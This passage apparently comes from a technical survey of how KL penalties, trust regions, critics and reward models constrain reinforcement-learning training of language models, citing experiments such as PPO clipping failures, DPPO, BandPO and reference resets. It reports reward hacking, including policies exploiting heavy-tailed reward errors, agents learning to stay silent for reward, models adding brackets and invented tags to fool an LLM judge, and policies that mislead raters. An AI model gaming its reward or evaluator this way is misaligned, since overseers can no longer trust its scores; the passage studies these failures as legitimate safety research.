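One reply to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum version of the work, is that training would have to sample the extreme outputs before it could learn to favour them, and developers could easily spot such outliers. The authors agreed, and changed their claim to say that detection could be "difficult" rather than "impossible". In the second row of the table, the reference model exceeds a reward of a million once in $10^{18}$ outputs, so ordinary sampling would never find such an output. The theorem proves that policies favouring these outputs exist, but not that training reaches them. The authors worry more about future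 methods in which a model explores possibilities internally, where people can't watch for outliers.

For a learned goal, the result is less alarming than its name suggests. The policies in the proof behave like the reference nearly all the time, so the penalty preserves most of the old behaviour. The average true value stays where it was instead of improving. But if the true value is also heavy-tailed, for example because a few outputs would be catastrophic, a small KL divergence places essentially no limit on its average, as the authors say in their replies. Capping how many times more likely any action may become would still help. With a cap of 100, an output that the reference produces once in a billion times could rise to at most one in ten million.

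### When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

Even with a well-behaved reward, the penalty can only protect goals that the reference has. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference that learned by imitating people whom the developers trust. A policy can be close to the imitation without being close to the people. Suppose the people never take some action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 0.005 because it has seen limited data. The people's divergence from the imitation is only about 0.005. A policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes that action.

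Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave. It gives each hypothesis a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of a program that computes it, and updates the weights on what it observes. For any event that hasn't happened before, each hypothesis has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, and then predicts that the people will pursue some other objective as well as possible. Describing this switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits, so the counterpart starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Because the two have made the same predictions so far, no amount of past data can change the ratio of their weights.

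The imitator must therefore keep some probability on the switch, and a policy trained for reward can exploit it. The theorem states that after any new event there is a policy with nearly the highest achievable value whose divergence from the imitator has a fixed limit. The limit depends on the length of the programs needed to describe the objective, the event and one number related to the target value, but not on how long the policy then runs. If $\Delta$ were 30 bits, the policy could make the switch with a total divergence of about 21 nats, and nothing it did afterwards would add to that.

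More training data raises the limit only by using up the simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that remains grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The danger also depends on the assumption, which they support with earlier work, that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are likely to be harmful.

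No real model is an imitator of this kind, so they ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral served as the reference and also wrote the student's lines. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms) for each 256-token conversation.

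The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and receives a reward of 0.5. Once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so the agents used much of their KL budget in the first few turns and very little after that. A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the reference does at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent like this even that often. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained Mixtral's teaching as better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% of those with the 20-nat agents.

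Lengthening the conversation under the same total budget lowered the average divergence per token, but silence remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. Low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a long conversation is normal. Cohen and colleagues set a hard budget because they couldn't find a fixed penalty that worked. Either the agent found a strategy with enough reward to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. The two-behaviour example is sensitive to the ratio of reward to $\beta$ in the same way.

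The experiment supports part of the theory. A predictive model does allow simple behaviour that its human sources would rarely show, and training can find it. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't confirm that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple. The agents also didn't acquire a dangerous goal.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If three such hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. When the hypotheses disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. As long as the true description of the people being imitated is among the plausible hypotheses, any policy within a given divergence of this imitator is also within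 that divergence of those people. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model.

In the forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objects that this kind of safety stops working once somebody wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replies that if developers can extend past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extend a notion of normal behaviour too. The first answers that rewards extend further, because people can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria without being able to judge every step. This seems right for tasks with a clear result, but it also means that the penalty will tend to be weakest, or to interfere most, on the tasks where a model's goals matter most.

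Another reader suggests applying the penalty at several scales, so that a conversation has to look normal both token by token and in a short summary. A teacher who never speaks would stand out in the summary, even though each further silence is easy to predict. A KL penalty toward the people themselves would catch the silence automatically, but developers can only measure divergence from a model that imitates them.

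## Critics and reward models that must keep up with the policy

Limiting how fast the policy changes can help the parts of a training system that evaluate the policy. Many reinforcement-learning programs train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward the current policy will collect from each state. Researchers call this method actor-critic, where the actor is the policy. PPO usually computes its advantages from a critic's estimates. Whenever the policy changes, the correct estimates change too, so the critic has to follow the policy, just as the policy had to follow the reward when developers changed it.

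Suppose the critic holds a single number, and each update closes a fraction $b$ of the gap between that number and its target. If the target moves by $d$ per update, the gap settles at $d/b$. With $b=0.1$ and $d=0.01$, the critic ends up 0.1 behind. Halving the policy's speed or doubling $b$ halves the gap.

### Walton's adiabatic theorem

*An Adiabatic Theorem for Policy Tracking with TD-learning* (Walton, 2020) extends this reasoning to a critic with a separate estimate for every state. Physicists call a change adiabatic if it is slow enough for a system to stay close to its resting state throughout. In Walton's setting, a transition matrix, $P$, lists the probability of moving from each state to every other. These probabilities depend on both the policy and the environment, so $P$ changes whenever the policy does.

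The mix of states the agent visits has to keep up with this matrix. Under a fixed policy it settles into a stationary distribution, the long-run share of time in each state. Let $\rho$ be the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions from any two starting states. Each step multiplies the influence of the starting state by at most $\rho$. By the adiabatic theorem, if $\rho$ stays below a fixed number less than 1 and the step-to-step change in the matrix shrinks to zero, the mix of states converges on the stationary distribution of the current matrix. If the matrix keeps changing by up to $\eta$ per step, the gap between the two is at most about $\eta\rho/(1-\rho)^2$, by the same argument. For $\rho=0.9$ and $\eta=0.001$, this bound is 0.09.

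The theorem doesn't require the policy to settle. Changes proportional to $1/t$ at step $t$ shrink to zero but add up to infinity, so the policy can travel any distance while the mix of states keeps up. Because only the speed of change matters, this is a much closer parallel to slow change in tipping theory than anything a trust region does for the policy itself.

The critic in Walton's paper learns by temporal-difference learning. When the agent moves from state $x$ to state $y$ and collects reward $r$, the critic changes its estimate for $x$:

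$$V(x)\leftarrow V(x)+\alpha\,\big[r+\gamma V(y)-V(x)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The target is the one set of values for which the bracket averages zero in every state. Walton shows that if the transition probabilities change by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation in any state, no target value moves by more than $\gamma r_{max}\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $r_{max}$ is the largest reward.

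A trust region therefore limits how fast the critic's target can move, though often loosely. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a KL limit of 0.01 in every state allows a value to move by up to 6.4 in one update, though no value can exceed 10. A limit of 0.0001 reduces this to 0.64. TRPO's limit on the average KL does not guarantee these bounds, because the policy can change completely in a rarely visited state.

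Walton describes how quickly things change with three exponents, which have nothing to do with the discount factor $\gamma$.

| Exponent | What it describes at step $t$ | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma_P$ | The transition matrix changes by at most about $t^{-\gamma_P}$ | The policy settles sooner |
| $\gamma_\alpha$ | The critic's learning rate is about $t^{-\gamma_\alpha}$ | The critic slows down sooner |
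| $\gamma_\pi$ | The least-visited state has a long-run share of at least about $t^{-\gamma_\pi}$ | The policy may neglect some states sooner |

The critic tracks the policy if

$$\gamma_P>\gamma_\alpha+\gamma_\pi.$$

The single-number critic shows why. The estimate for a state changes only when the agent visits that state, so the average rate of correction is the learning rate times the frequency of visits, or about $t^{-(\gamma_\alpha+\gamma_\pi)}$. The target moves at a speed of about $t^{-\gamma_P}$. Dividing this speed by the rate of correction gives a gap of about $t^{-(\gamma_P-\gamma_\alpha-\gamma_\pi)}$, which shrinks only when the condition holds. Walton's bound also includes a random-error term that vanishes if $\gamma_\alpha>3\gamma_\pi$. He conjectures that $\gamma_\alpha>\gamma_\pi$ would be enough.

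If $\gamma_\alpha=0.6$ and $\gamma_\pi=0.1$, the threshold for $\gamma_P$ is 0.7. At $\gamma_P=0.8$, the gap shrinks as $t^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes a run a thousand times longer. At $\gamma_P=0.6$, the bound grows with time, and Walton doesn't expect the critic to converge on the current values. When $\gamma_P$ is above 0.85, random error dominates the bound, and the critic's error shrinks at the same rate as it would with a fixed policy.

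A critic that fails the condition falls behind the policy without tipping. Each correction moves its estimates, on average, towards a single target, and there is no second attractor. If the policy stops changing and the agent keeps visiting every state, the critic catches up, whatever its current estimates. It resembles Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau's system that falls ever further behind without tipping.

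Walton also assumes that the policy changes independently of the critic. In real actor-critic training, the policy is updated using the critic's estimates, so an error in the critic affects how the policy changes next. Walton expects similar conclusions to hold in that case but doesn't prove them.

### When the policy acts on the critic's estimates

With this feedback, a policy that moves too fast can do permanent damage. As an illustration, not a published experiment, suppose an agent chooses between option A, worth 0, and option B, worth 1. The critic knows the value of A but starts with an estimate of $v=-1$ for B. The policy chooses B with probability $p$, which starts at one half, and $\theta$ is the log-odds of $p$. On average,

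$$\frac{dv}{dt}=p\,(1-v),\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt}=k\,v.$$

The critic learns about B only when the policy chooses it, which is why $p$ appears in the first equation. The second equation is the natural gradient, and $k$ is the policy's speed relative to the critic's. While $v$ is negative, the policy moves away from B, so the critic gets less evidence that B is good.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating up to the moment when $v$ reaches zero gives

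$$k\,(1-\ln 2)=\ln 2-\ln(1+e^{\theta_{min}}),$$

where $\theta_{min}$ is the lowest log-odds that the policy reaches. The right-hand side is always less than $\ln 2$, so the estimate can recover only if $k$ is below $\ln 2/(1-\ln 2)\approx 2.26$. At $k=2$, the probability of choosing B falls to 7.6% before the estimate turns positive, and the policy then comes round to B. At $k=3$, the estimate stalls at about $-0.44$ and the policy abandons B for good.

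A policy that stays below a critical speed keeps an option that a faster one would lose. This isn't strictly rate-induced tipping, because the policy isn't an outside input. The result also depends on the update rule. With an ordinary policy gradient, which pushes less as B becomes rare, the policy always recovers in this model. Making the agent try B occasionally would also guarantee recovery.

Researchers analyze this kind of feedback with two-timescale stochastic approximation, in which two noisy learning processes run together at very different speeds. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) relies on a standard theorem by Borkar. The theorem requires that, for each fixed value of the slow component, the fast one has a single stable resting point that varies continuously with that value. Under this condition, the fast component tracks the moving point, and in the long run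 the slow component behaves as if the fast one had already settled.

In *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis make the actor learn more slowly than the critic. Both step sizes shrink over time, but the actor's shrinks faster, so the ratio of actor step to critic step goes to zero. They also scale down the actor's step when the critic's parameters are large, so that an extreme estimate can't move the policy far. This is a kind of cap on policy movement, but on the weights rather than the KL divergence. They prove that, with a suitable critic, the gradient of the policy's true performance repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero.

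A slope of zero doesn't mean the policy is good. In the two-option example, the true slope also goes to zero as the probability of choosing B goes to zero, because $p(1-p)$ does.

Either the actor or the critic can be the slower component. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) analyses the case where the critic is slower, so that its value estimates are almost constant relative to the policy. The policy settles on the best actions for the current estimates, and the estimates then approximately follow the update for an optimal policy. So these proofs need a large difference in speed, and slowing the policy is only one way to get it.

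In a finite training run, the policy can change too slowly as well as too quickly. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies a policy, or actor, that learns from a critic while both update at every step. The actor's step size is proportional to $t^{-\sigma}$ and the critic's to $t^{-\nu}$, with $\sigma$ larger than $\nu$. The policy's drift adds about $t^{-2(\sigma-\nu)}$, the squared ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's, to the critic's mean squared error. Noise adds about $t^{-\nu}$ to the same error. The policy's slow progress adds about $t^{-(1-\sigma)}$ to the bound on the squared slope of its performance. These rates omit logarithms and the error that remains when the critic can't represent the true values.

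| $\sigma$ | $\nu$ | Drift of the policy | Noise | Slow progress of the policy | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | $t^{-0.2}$ | $t^{-0.4}$ | $t^{-0.5}$ | $t^{-0.2}$ |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $t^{-0.4}$ | $t^{-0.4}$ | $t^{-0.4}$ | $t^{-0.4}$ |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | $t^{-0.8}$ | $t^{-0.4}$ | $t^{-0.2}$ | $t^{-0.2}$ |

Wu and colleagues recommend the middle row, where the terms balance. Halving the bound there takes about 5.7 times as many steps, versus 32 times as many in either of the other rows. *Non-asymptotic Convergence Analysis of Two Time-scale (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) likewise finds that the critic tracks best when $\sigma=1.5\nu$.

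Wu and colleagues' results depend on a critic that is linear in a fixed set of features. They also assume that the pull towards the correct estimates stays above a minimum strength for every policy, much as Ashwin and colleagues do for a moving attractor. A neural-network critic might have several resting points, in which case a policy that changes quickly could in principle leave the critic stuck at the wrong one.

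### Frozen and retrained reward models

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers that an early version of the policy generated. People mark the better answer in each pair, and the reward model learns to score that answer higher. Developers then often freeze the reward model while the policy trains against it. As the policy changes, it generates answers unlike those in the pairs, and the scores may become less accurate.

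If the reward model is frozen, a KL limit on each update only delays the point at which the policy leaves the range where the reward model is reliable. Suppose the mean of the Gaussian policy from earlier moves by 0.028 per update, and the reward model is reliable only within 0.5 of the mean of its training data. The policy leaves that range after 18 updates. Cutting the KL limit to a quarter halves each step, so the policy leaves after 36 updates instead. A penalty on the total distance from the starting point can keep the policy within the range.

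If the developers retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers, speed does matter. In the same example, they would have to retrain at least every 17 updates at the faster speed, or every 35 at the slower one. But to cover a distance of 5, they would need about ten rounds of retraining at either speed. Slowing the policy would give people more time to make the new judgements, but they would have to make just as many.

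Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trace this kind of retraining to Christiano and colleagues (2017) in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They note that it can be costly, so developers often use a KL penalty to keep the policy's answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

Retraining also works only if the new human judgements are right. If the policy has learned to write answers that mislead raters, the updated reward model will reproduce the raters' mistakes, however promptly it is retrained.

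### Reference resets and flat regions

Ackermann and colleagues offer another way to keep a frozen reward model accurate. They argue that its accuracy depends on where the policy moves as well as how far. Their first evidence comes from reference resets, in which developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy.

They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled pairs of summaries, and they used these labels to train a smaller reward model for the policies to learn from. They could then use the gold model as the standard for judging the policies' summaries. They trained the policies with a variant of GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference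 summary.

| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets have the same effect on the optimum as weakening the penalty, since $i$ periods at $\beta$ have the same optimum as a single period at $\beta/i$ with the original reference. But a weaker penalty did not fully explain the benefit of resets in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on Pythia 1B. They tried a range of lower fixed values of $\beta$, and none matched the resets. They also kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to $\beta/i$ in period $i$, which gave each period the same theoretical optimum as its counterpart with resets. This schedule did better than a fixed $\beta$ but still fell short of the resets.

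The optimum alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The theoretical match assumes that training converges in each period, which may not happen in practice. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it has just found, whereas a weaker pull towards the original model doesn't.

They describe that region as flat because small changes to the policy's weights hardly reduce its reward. In a run with Pythia 1B, the policy gradient grew sharply after each reset while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the region became flatter, and the reward model's errors on the policy's current answers decreased. Resetting as soon as the reward stalls would miss most of this improvement. Longer periods between resets generally gave better results but needed many more training steps, so the team chose 200 steps per period.

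The proposed link between flatness and accuracy is that penalising large gradients steers training towards flat maxima, where the reward model rarely gives very different scores to two similar answers that the policy might write. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, a large difference in the model's scores for them must be an error, so the model makes fewer of these errors at a flat maximum.

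The last step comes with a formula. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers never differ by more than $m$, and let $q$ be the probability that two answers from the policy are similar but have scores more than $K$ apart, where $K$ is larger than $m$. The reward model's loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(s(K)-s(m)\big)^2\,q,$$

where $s(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference. With $m=0.1$, $K=3$ and $q=0.1$, the excess is at least 0.037. For comparison, guessing every preference at random gives a total loss of 0.69.

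The formula proves that sharp jumps imply errors, but a flat region can also be inaccurate, because a reward model can be wrong by the same amount over a wide area. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if such regions exist, their method could encourage reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward). The argument for flatness also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. And the true reward may not be smooth, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

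Their more direct test penalizes the size of the gradient itself, with no KL penalty. On the summaries, stronger gradient penalties led to lower reward-model loss for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. With a strong enough penalty, the loss fell below its starting value, so the frozen reward model was more accurate on the policy's new answers than on its original ones. This is good evidence that moving away from the starting policy doesn't always make a reward model less accurate.

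The gradient penalty also did well on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano compared the answers with reference answers. For Qwen 2.5 3B, it raised the win rate to 59.2%, versus 52.8% for a KL penalty and 49.2% for reference resets. The resets also did slightly worse than the KL penalty for the 1.5B model, so their large advantage on summaries doesn't hold for every task.

In another experiment, Qwen 2.5 1.5B was trained to solve school mathematics problems, with its work judged by a language model that had the correct answers. Its accuracy on the test problems was 37.5% before training. This rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with a gradient penalty, but fell to 1.9% with neither. In the unpenalised runs, the team saw models adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags, which led the judge to give high scores. The judge stayed fixed throughout, so the penalties helped by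 constraining where the policy went. The team did not tune either penalty's strength here, and a better KL coefficient might have narrowed the gap between them.

### What an accurate evaluator preserves

A good critic tracks whatever reward is in force, so when developers replace the reward, it soon gives accurate estimates of the new returns. The policy then gets more reliable gradients towards the new reward and may lose its old goal sooner than it would with a poor critic.

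Retraining the reward model protects a goal better if the people who judge the answers apply the same standard throughout. The model can then extend that standard to new kinds of answers as the policy begins to produce them, and training keeps rewarding the policy for meeting the standard. This protects the goal only if the judgements cover situations where pursuing some other goal would lead to different answers.

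In the CoinRun agent's training levels, even a critic that tracked the policy perfectly would have given the same estimates for "get the coin" and "go right", so it couldn't have steered training towards the coin.

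## Training experiments and published recipes: do the limits hold?

PPO often exceeds its limit in practice. Wang and colleagues set the clipping band to 0.8 to 1.2 but measured probability ratios above 4 on almost all of their benchmark tasks. At a ratio of 4, an action's probability rises from 10% to 40% in one update. They mainly blame the flaw described earlier, in which other examples keep pushing a ratio outward after it has been clipped. Across a million samples, the overall gradient pointed in this harmful direction 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

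### What the ratio misses

The policy can change a lot even when the ratio stays inside the band. A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given point. The table compares a rare token with a common one. It gives the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, treating all the other tokens as a single alternative.

| Change in the token's probability | Ratio | Probability shifted | KL divergence | Inside a band of 0.8 to 1.2? |
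|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.003 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.0009 | No |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.18 | Yes |

Clipping acts only on the first change, although the second moves 95 times as much probability and has a KL divergence about 200 times as large.

Clipping leaves little room to reinforce a rare token that turns out to be useful. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.08, which can rise by at most 0.016 before it reaches the edge of the band. To let it rise by 0.4, the upper edge would have to be at 6 times the old probability, which would put no limit on a token that already has a probability of 0.8. Rare tokens come up often enough for this to matter. In a sample from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of the total, according to *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*.

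The ratio can also be wrong before any update. Developers usually generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another. Rounding and small software differences make the two programs give slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch. For a rare token, a tiny absolute difference can be a large relative one, so its ratio may start well away from 1.

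### Limits on the probability shifted

Qi and colleagues' method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), replaces the ratio with a more direct measure of change. In its simplest version, training stops pushing a sampled token's probability away from its old value once it has moved by more than a fixed amount, such as 0.15. That limit allows the rise from 0.001 to 0.003 but prevents any further push after the fall from 0.99 to 0.80.

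This measure can also miss changes in the policy. In the earlier example with three actions, it registers zero change because the sampled action keeps its probability while the probabilities of the other two change. A fuller version of DPPO also tracks the 20 most probable tokens, which would reveal the change. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the two versions performed about equally well.

BandPO starts from a KL limit on the whole distribution. For each token, it finds the highest and lowest probability that any policy within the limit could give that token, and clips the probability ratio at the corresponding values. Li and colleagues prove that at these extremes the probabilities of all the other tokens keep their proportions to one another, so the program has to solve for only one number.

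The table shows where each rule stops pushing the policy further. DAPO, an open recipe for training reasoning models, raises the upper edge of the clipping band to 1.28. The last row assumes that BandPO measures KL in the same direction as TRPO.

| Rule | A token at 0.001 can rise to | A token at 0.99 can fall to |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, band of 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.0012 | 0.79 |
| DAPO, band of 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.0013 | 0.79 |
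| DPPO, shift of 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| BandPO, KL of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The newer rules protect common behaviour better, but they do much less to keep rare behaviour rare. Suppose a single token decides whether a model does something harmful, and its probability is 0.001. If training rewards that token, PPO's band allows it to reach 0.15 only after 28 updates, whereas DPPO's limit allows it in one. Developers who want a model to discover unusual solutions to maths problems will welcome the extra freedom. It is less welcome if they are relying on the trust region to hold back something the model almost never does. (As with PPO's clipping, a token can still end up past the limit.)

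### Whether better limits prevent collapse

Developers already train language models with learning rates of around one millionth, but in an experiment by Qi and colleagues, steps this small were not enough on their own to keep training stable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should eventually get nearly all of them right. In the runs without a trust region, the mismatch between the two programs' probabilities kept growing until performance collapsed. DPPO kept the mismatch low and reached nearly perfect scores.

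A trust region also failed when Qi and colleagues measured it from the wrong starting point. Some software uses the training program to recompute the old policy's probabilities, then limits the distance from those instead of from the probabilities that generated the answers. One method that did this collapsed. A stable version of DPPO also collapsed when the team made the same change.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilize an unstable method. Blocking updates that lowered the probability of a token in a poorly scoring answer by 0.5 or more was enough. A looser threshold of 0.8 didn't prevent the collapse. At most 0.5% of updates were over the 0.5 threshold, so they could easily have gone unnoticed in a log of the average change. This is a practical example of the earlier result that a limit on average KL allows a very large change in a rare situation.

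The small model gives the clearest evidence, because the team changed one thing at a time. In five larger sets of runs, on Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO stayed stable while competing methods often became unstable or collapsed.

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* compares further alternatives on four models, in six settings that include low-precision arithmetic, which tends to increase the mismatch. Without a trust region, performance dropped during training in three of the six settings. In the worst case, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on competition maths fell from 0.25 to 0.17. In some of the other settings, training without a trust region worked well, and ratio clipping made the results worse.

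The method that did best overall, Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), replaces DPPO's sudden cutoff with a gradual one. When an update would move a token's probability further from its old value, DRPO multiplies that token's update by $1-D/\delta$, where $D$ is the shift so far and $\delta$ is the limit. Beyond the limit the multiplier is negative, so training moves the probability back toward its old value.

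However, the published settings for the experiments give $\delta=12.5$. A probability can't shift by more than 1, so the multiplier would never fall below 0.92. Taken literally, this means the successful runs had almost no limit and never pulled a token back. The code may define $\delta$ differently. If 12.5 is $1/\delta$, for example, the limit would be a plausible 0.08. Until somebody clears this up, the experiments are weak evidence for any particular limit.

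The same work also tried an ordinary KL penalty toward the policy that generated the answers, which did worse than DRPO in all six settings. This is partly because training estimates the penalty from sampled tokens, and the version tested raises the probability of every token in the sample. For tokens from good answers, the penalty therefore always pushes in the same direction as the reward, whereas a penalty computed over all tokens would restrain that push.

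### Better limits and better scores

Li and colleagues compared BandPO with ordinary clipping and with DAPO's wider band on four models, using GRPO in every run. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, with 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Ordinary clipping | DAPO's band | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 39.5% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
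| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0% | 48.4% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.4% |

With ordinary clipping, the smallest model collapsed at around step 340 in every run. On the 3B model, entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over tokens, ended at about 0.02 with ordinary clipping and 0.2 with BandPO. During the first 50 steps with ordinary clipping, up to 60% of the clipped tokens had a probability below 0.2 that training was pushing up. With BandPO this share was close to zero, although the two methods clipped a similar number of tokens overall.

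A tighter limit wasn't always better. The 3B model scored 20.4% with a KL limit of 0.03, 22.0% with 0.05 and 20.3% with 0.10.

Tuning ordinary clipping carefully can close much of the gap. In *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B three times with each of several rules and tested the resulting models on the same three competitions.

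| Rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary clipping, band of 0.8 to 1.2 | 19.75% ± 0.10 |
| Ordinary clipping, best of five band widths | 22.60% ± 0.63 |
| KL limit, estimated from the sampled token | 23.42% ± 1.04 |
| KL limit, computed over all tokens | 19.11% ± 0.65 |

The estimated KL limit scored highest, but its lead over well-tuned clipping is smaller than the variation between runs. It is also equivalent to a ratio band. The estimate is $r-1-\ln r$, where $r$ is the ratio, so a limit of 0.07 allows ratios from 0.671 to 1.422. The full KL limit is the closest of the four rules to TRPO's constraint, and it scored lowest. But Wu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.07 for both KL rules, and the full version might have done better with another value.

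Together, the experiments are good evidence that large, rare changes in probability can destabilise training and that ratio clipping often fails to stop them. The evidence that a more faithful trust region produces a better model is weaker, because the results depend on the model and on how well the researchers tuned the alternatives.

### When the network stops telling situations apart

A policy can also collapse over many updates on a task that never changes. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots. They examined the activity of each network's last hidden layer, which the network uses to choose an action. Their main measure was the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in that activity. A low number means the network represents many different situations in nearly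 the same way.

This number declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight combinations of robot task and network type. In three games and three of the robot tasks, performance eventually collapsed as well. By then, most of the neurons in the layer were inactive, and the policy chose actions almost at random, with nearly the same probabilities in every situation. Its entropy was high, which people often take as a sign of healthy exploration.

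Clipping did not prevent this drastic change. Moalla and colleagues found that it became less effective as the representations deteriorated, and that each problem made the other worse. The likely reason is that when a network represents many situations alike, an update based on one of them also changes the policy in all the others, which clipping can't prevent.

Taking more gradient steps on each batch of data hastened the collapse. With fewer steps, it still came if training went on long enough, so slower change again only delayed it. The agents couldn't recover afterwards because their networks had also lost much of their ability to learn new targets, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

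The collapse doesn't fit rate-induced tipping very well. The game and the reward stayed the same, so there was no outside change for the policy to fall behind. The data and the critic's targets did change, but largely because the policy was changing. The agents also lost their skill altogether, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept a goal if they had kept the skill.

Moalla and colleagues made the collapse less severe by penalizing changes to the signals entering the last hidden layer. This limits changes in how the network represents situations as well as in how it acts in them. The idea is also promising for preserving dispositions, because a limit on action probabilities covers only the situations that come up in training, but their experiments didn't test whether it preserves them.

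A later paper, *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sets out to link PPO's loss of plasticity to a collapse in the spread of Gaussian policies. This would fit the earlier calculation, in which a KL limit allows smaller moves as the spread narrows. *Local Guidance, Global Impact* (2026) argues that developers need to reshape the trust region itself to keep a network learning as its task changes. Both papers are about helping a policy adapt rather than making it keep an old goal.

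### What published recipes do with the reference model

Recipes for training reasoning models differ most over the KL penalty toward a reference model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop it in *DAPO*. They argue that a model has to move far from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning, so it makes little sense to hold it back. DAPO still clips each update, but its objective has no term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour.

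Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* that their training collapsed without a KL penalty and was stable with $\beta=0.0001$.

It is surprising that such a weak penalty made a difference, because by the earlier calculation even one ten times as strong couldn't keep a model from anything the reward clearly favoured. The penalty may have helped where the reward was neutral. When two ways of writing an answer earn the same reward, random errors in the gradient can move the policy from one to the other, and even a weak penalty can pull it back towards the reference because the reward doesn't pull the other way. The penalty may also help preserve dispositions that don't affect the reward, but at this strength the pull is slow, and it acts only on behaviour that the training prompts bring out.

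*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a recipe for unusually long training runs, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. At the same time, it resets the optimiser, which uses running averages of past gradients to shape each update.

Moonshot AI moves the reference even more often when training its Kimi models. According to *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, both Kimi K1.5 and its 2026 successor Kimi K2.5 penalize the squared logarithm of the probability ratio. This ratio compares the new policy with the one that generated the current batch of answers, so the penalty limits each update.

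We can compare these recipes by asking how a policy would change if training continued with the same reward for every answer.

| Recipe | What the policy would return to |
|---|---|
| DAPO | Nothing, since there is no pull |
| Visual-spatial reasoning | The starting model, very slowly |
| ProRL | The copy from the latest reset |
| Kimi K2.5 | The policy that generated the latest batch |

Only the visual-spatial recipe would bring back the original behaviour. The others can keep training stable, but they don't preserve the model's starting point.

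### What training curves can reveal

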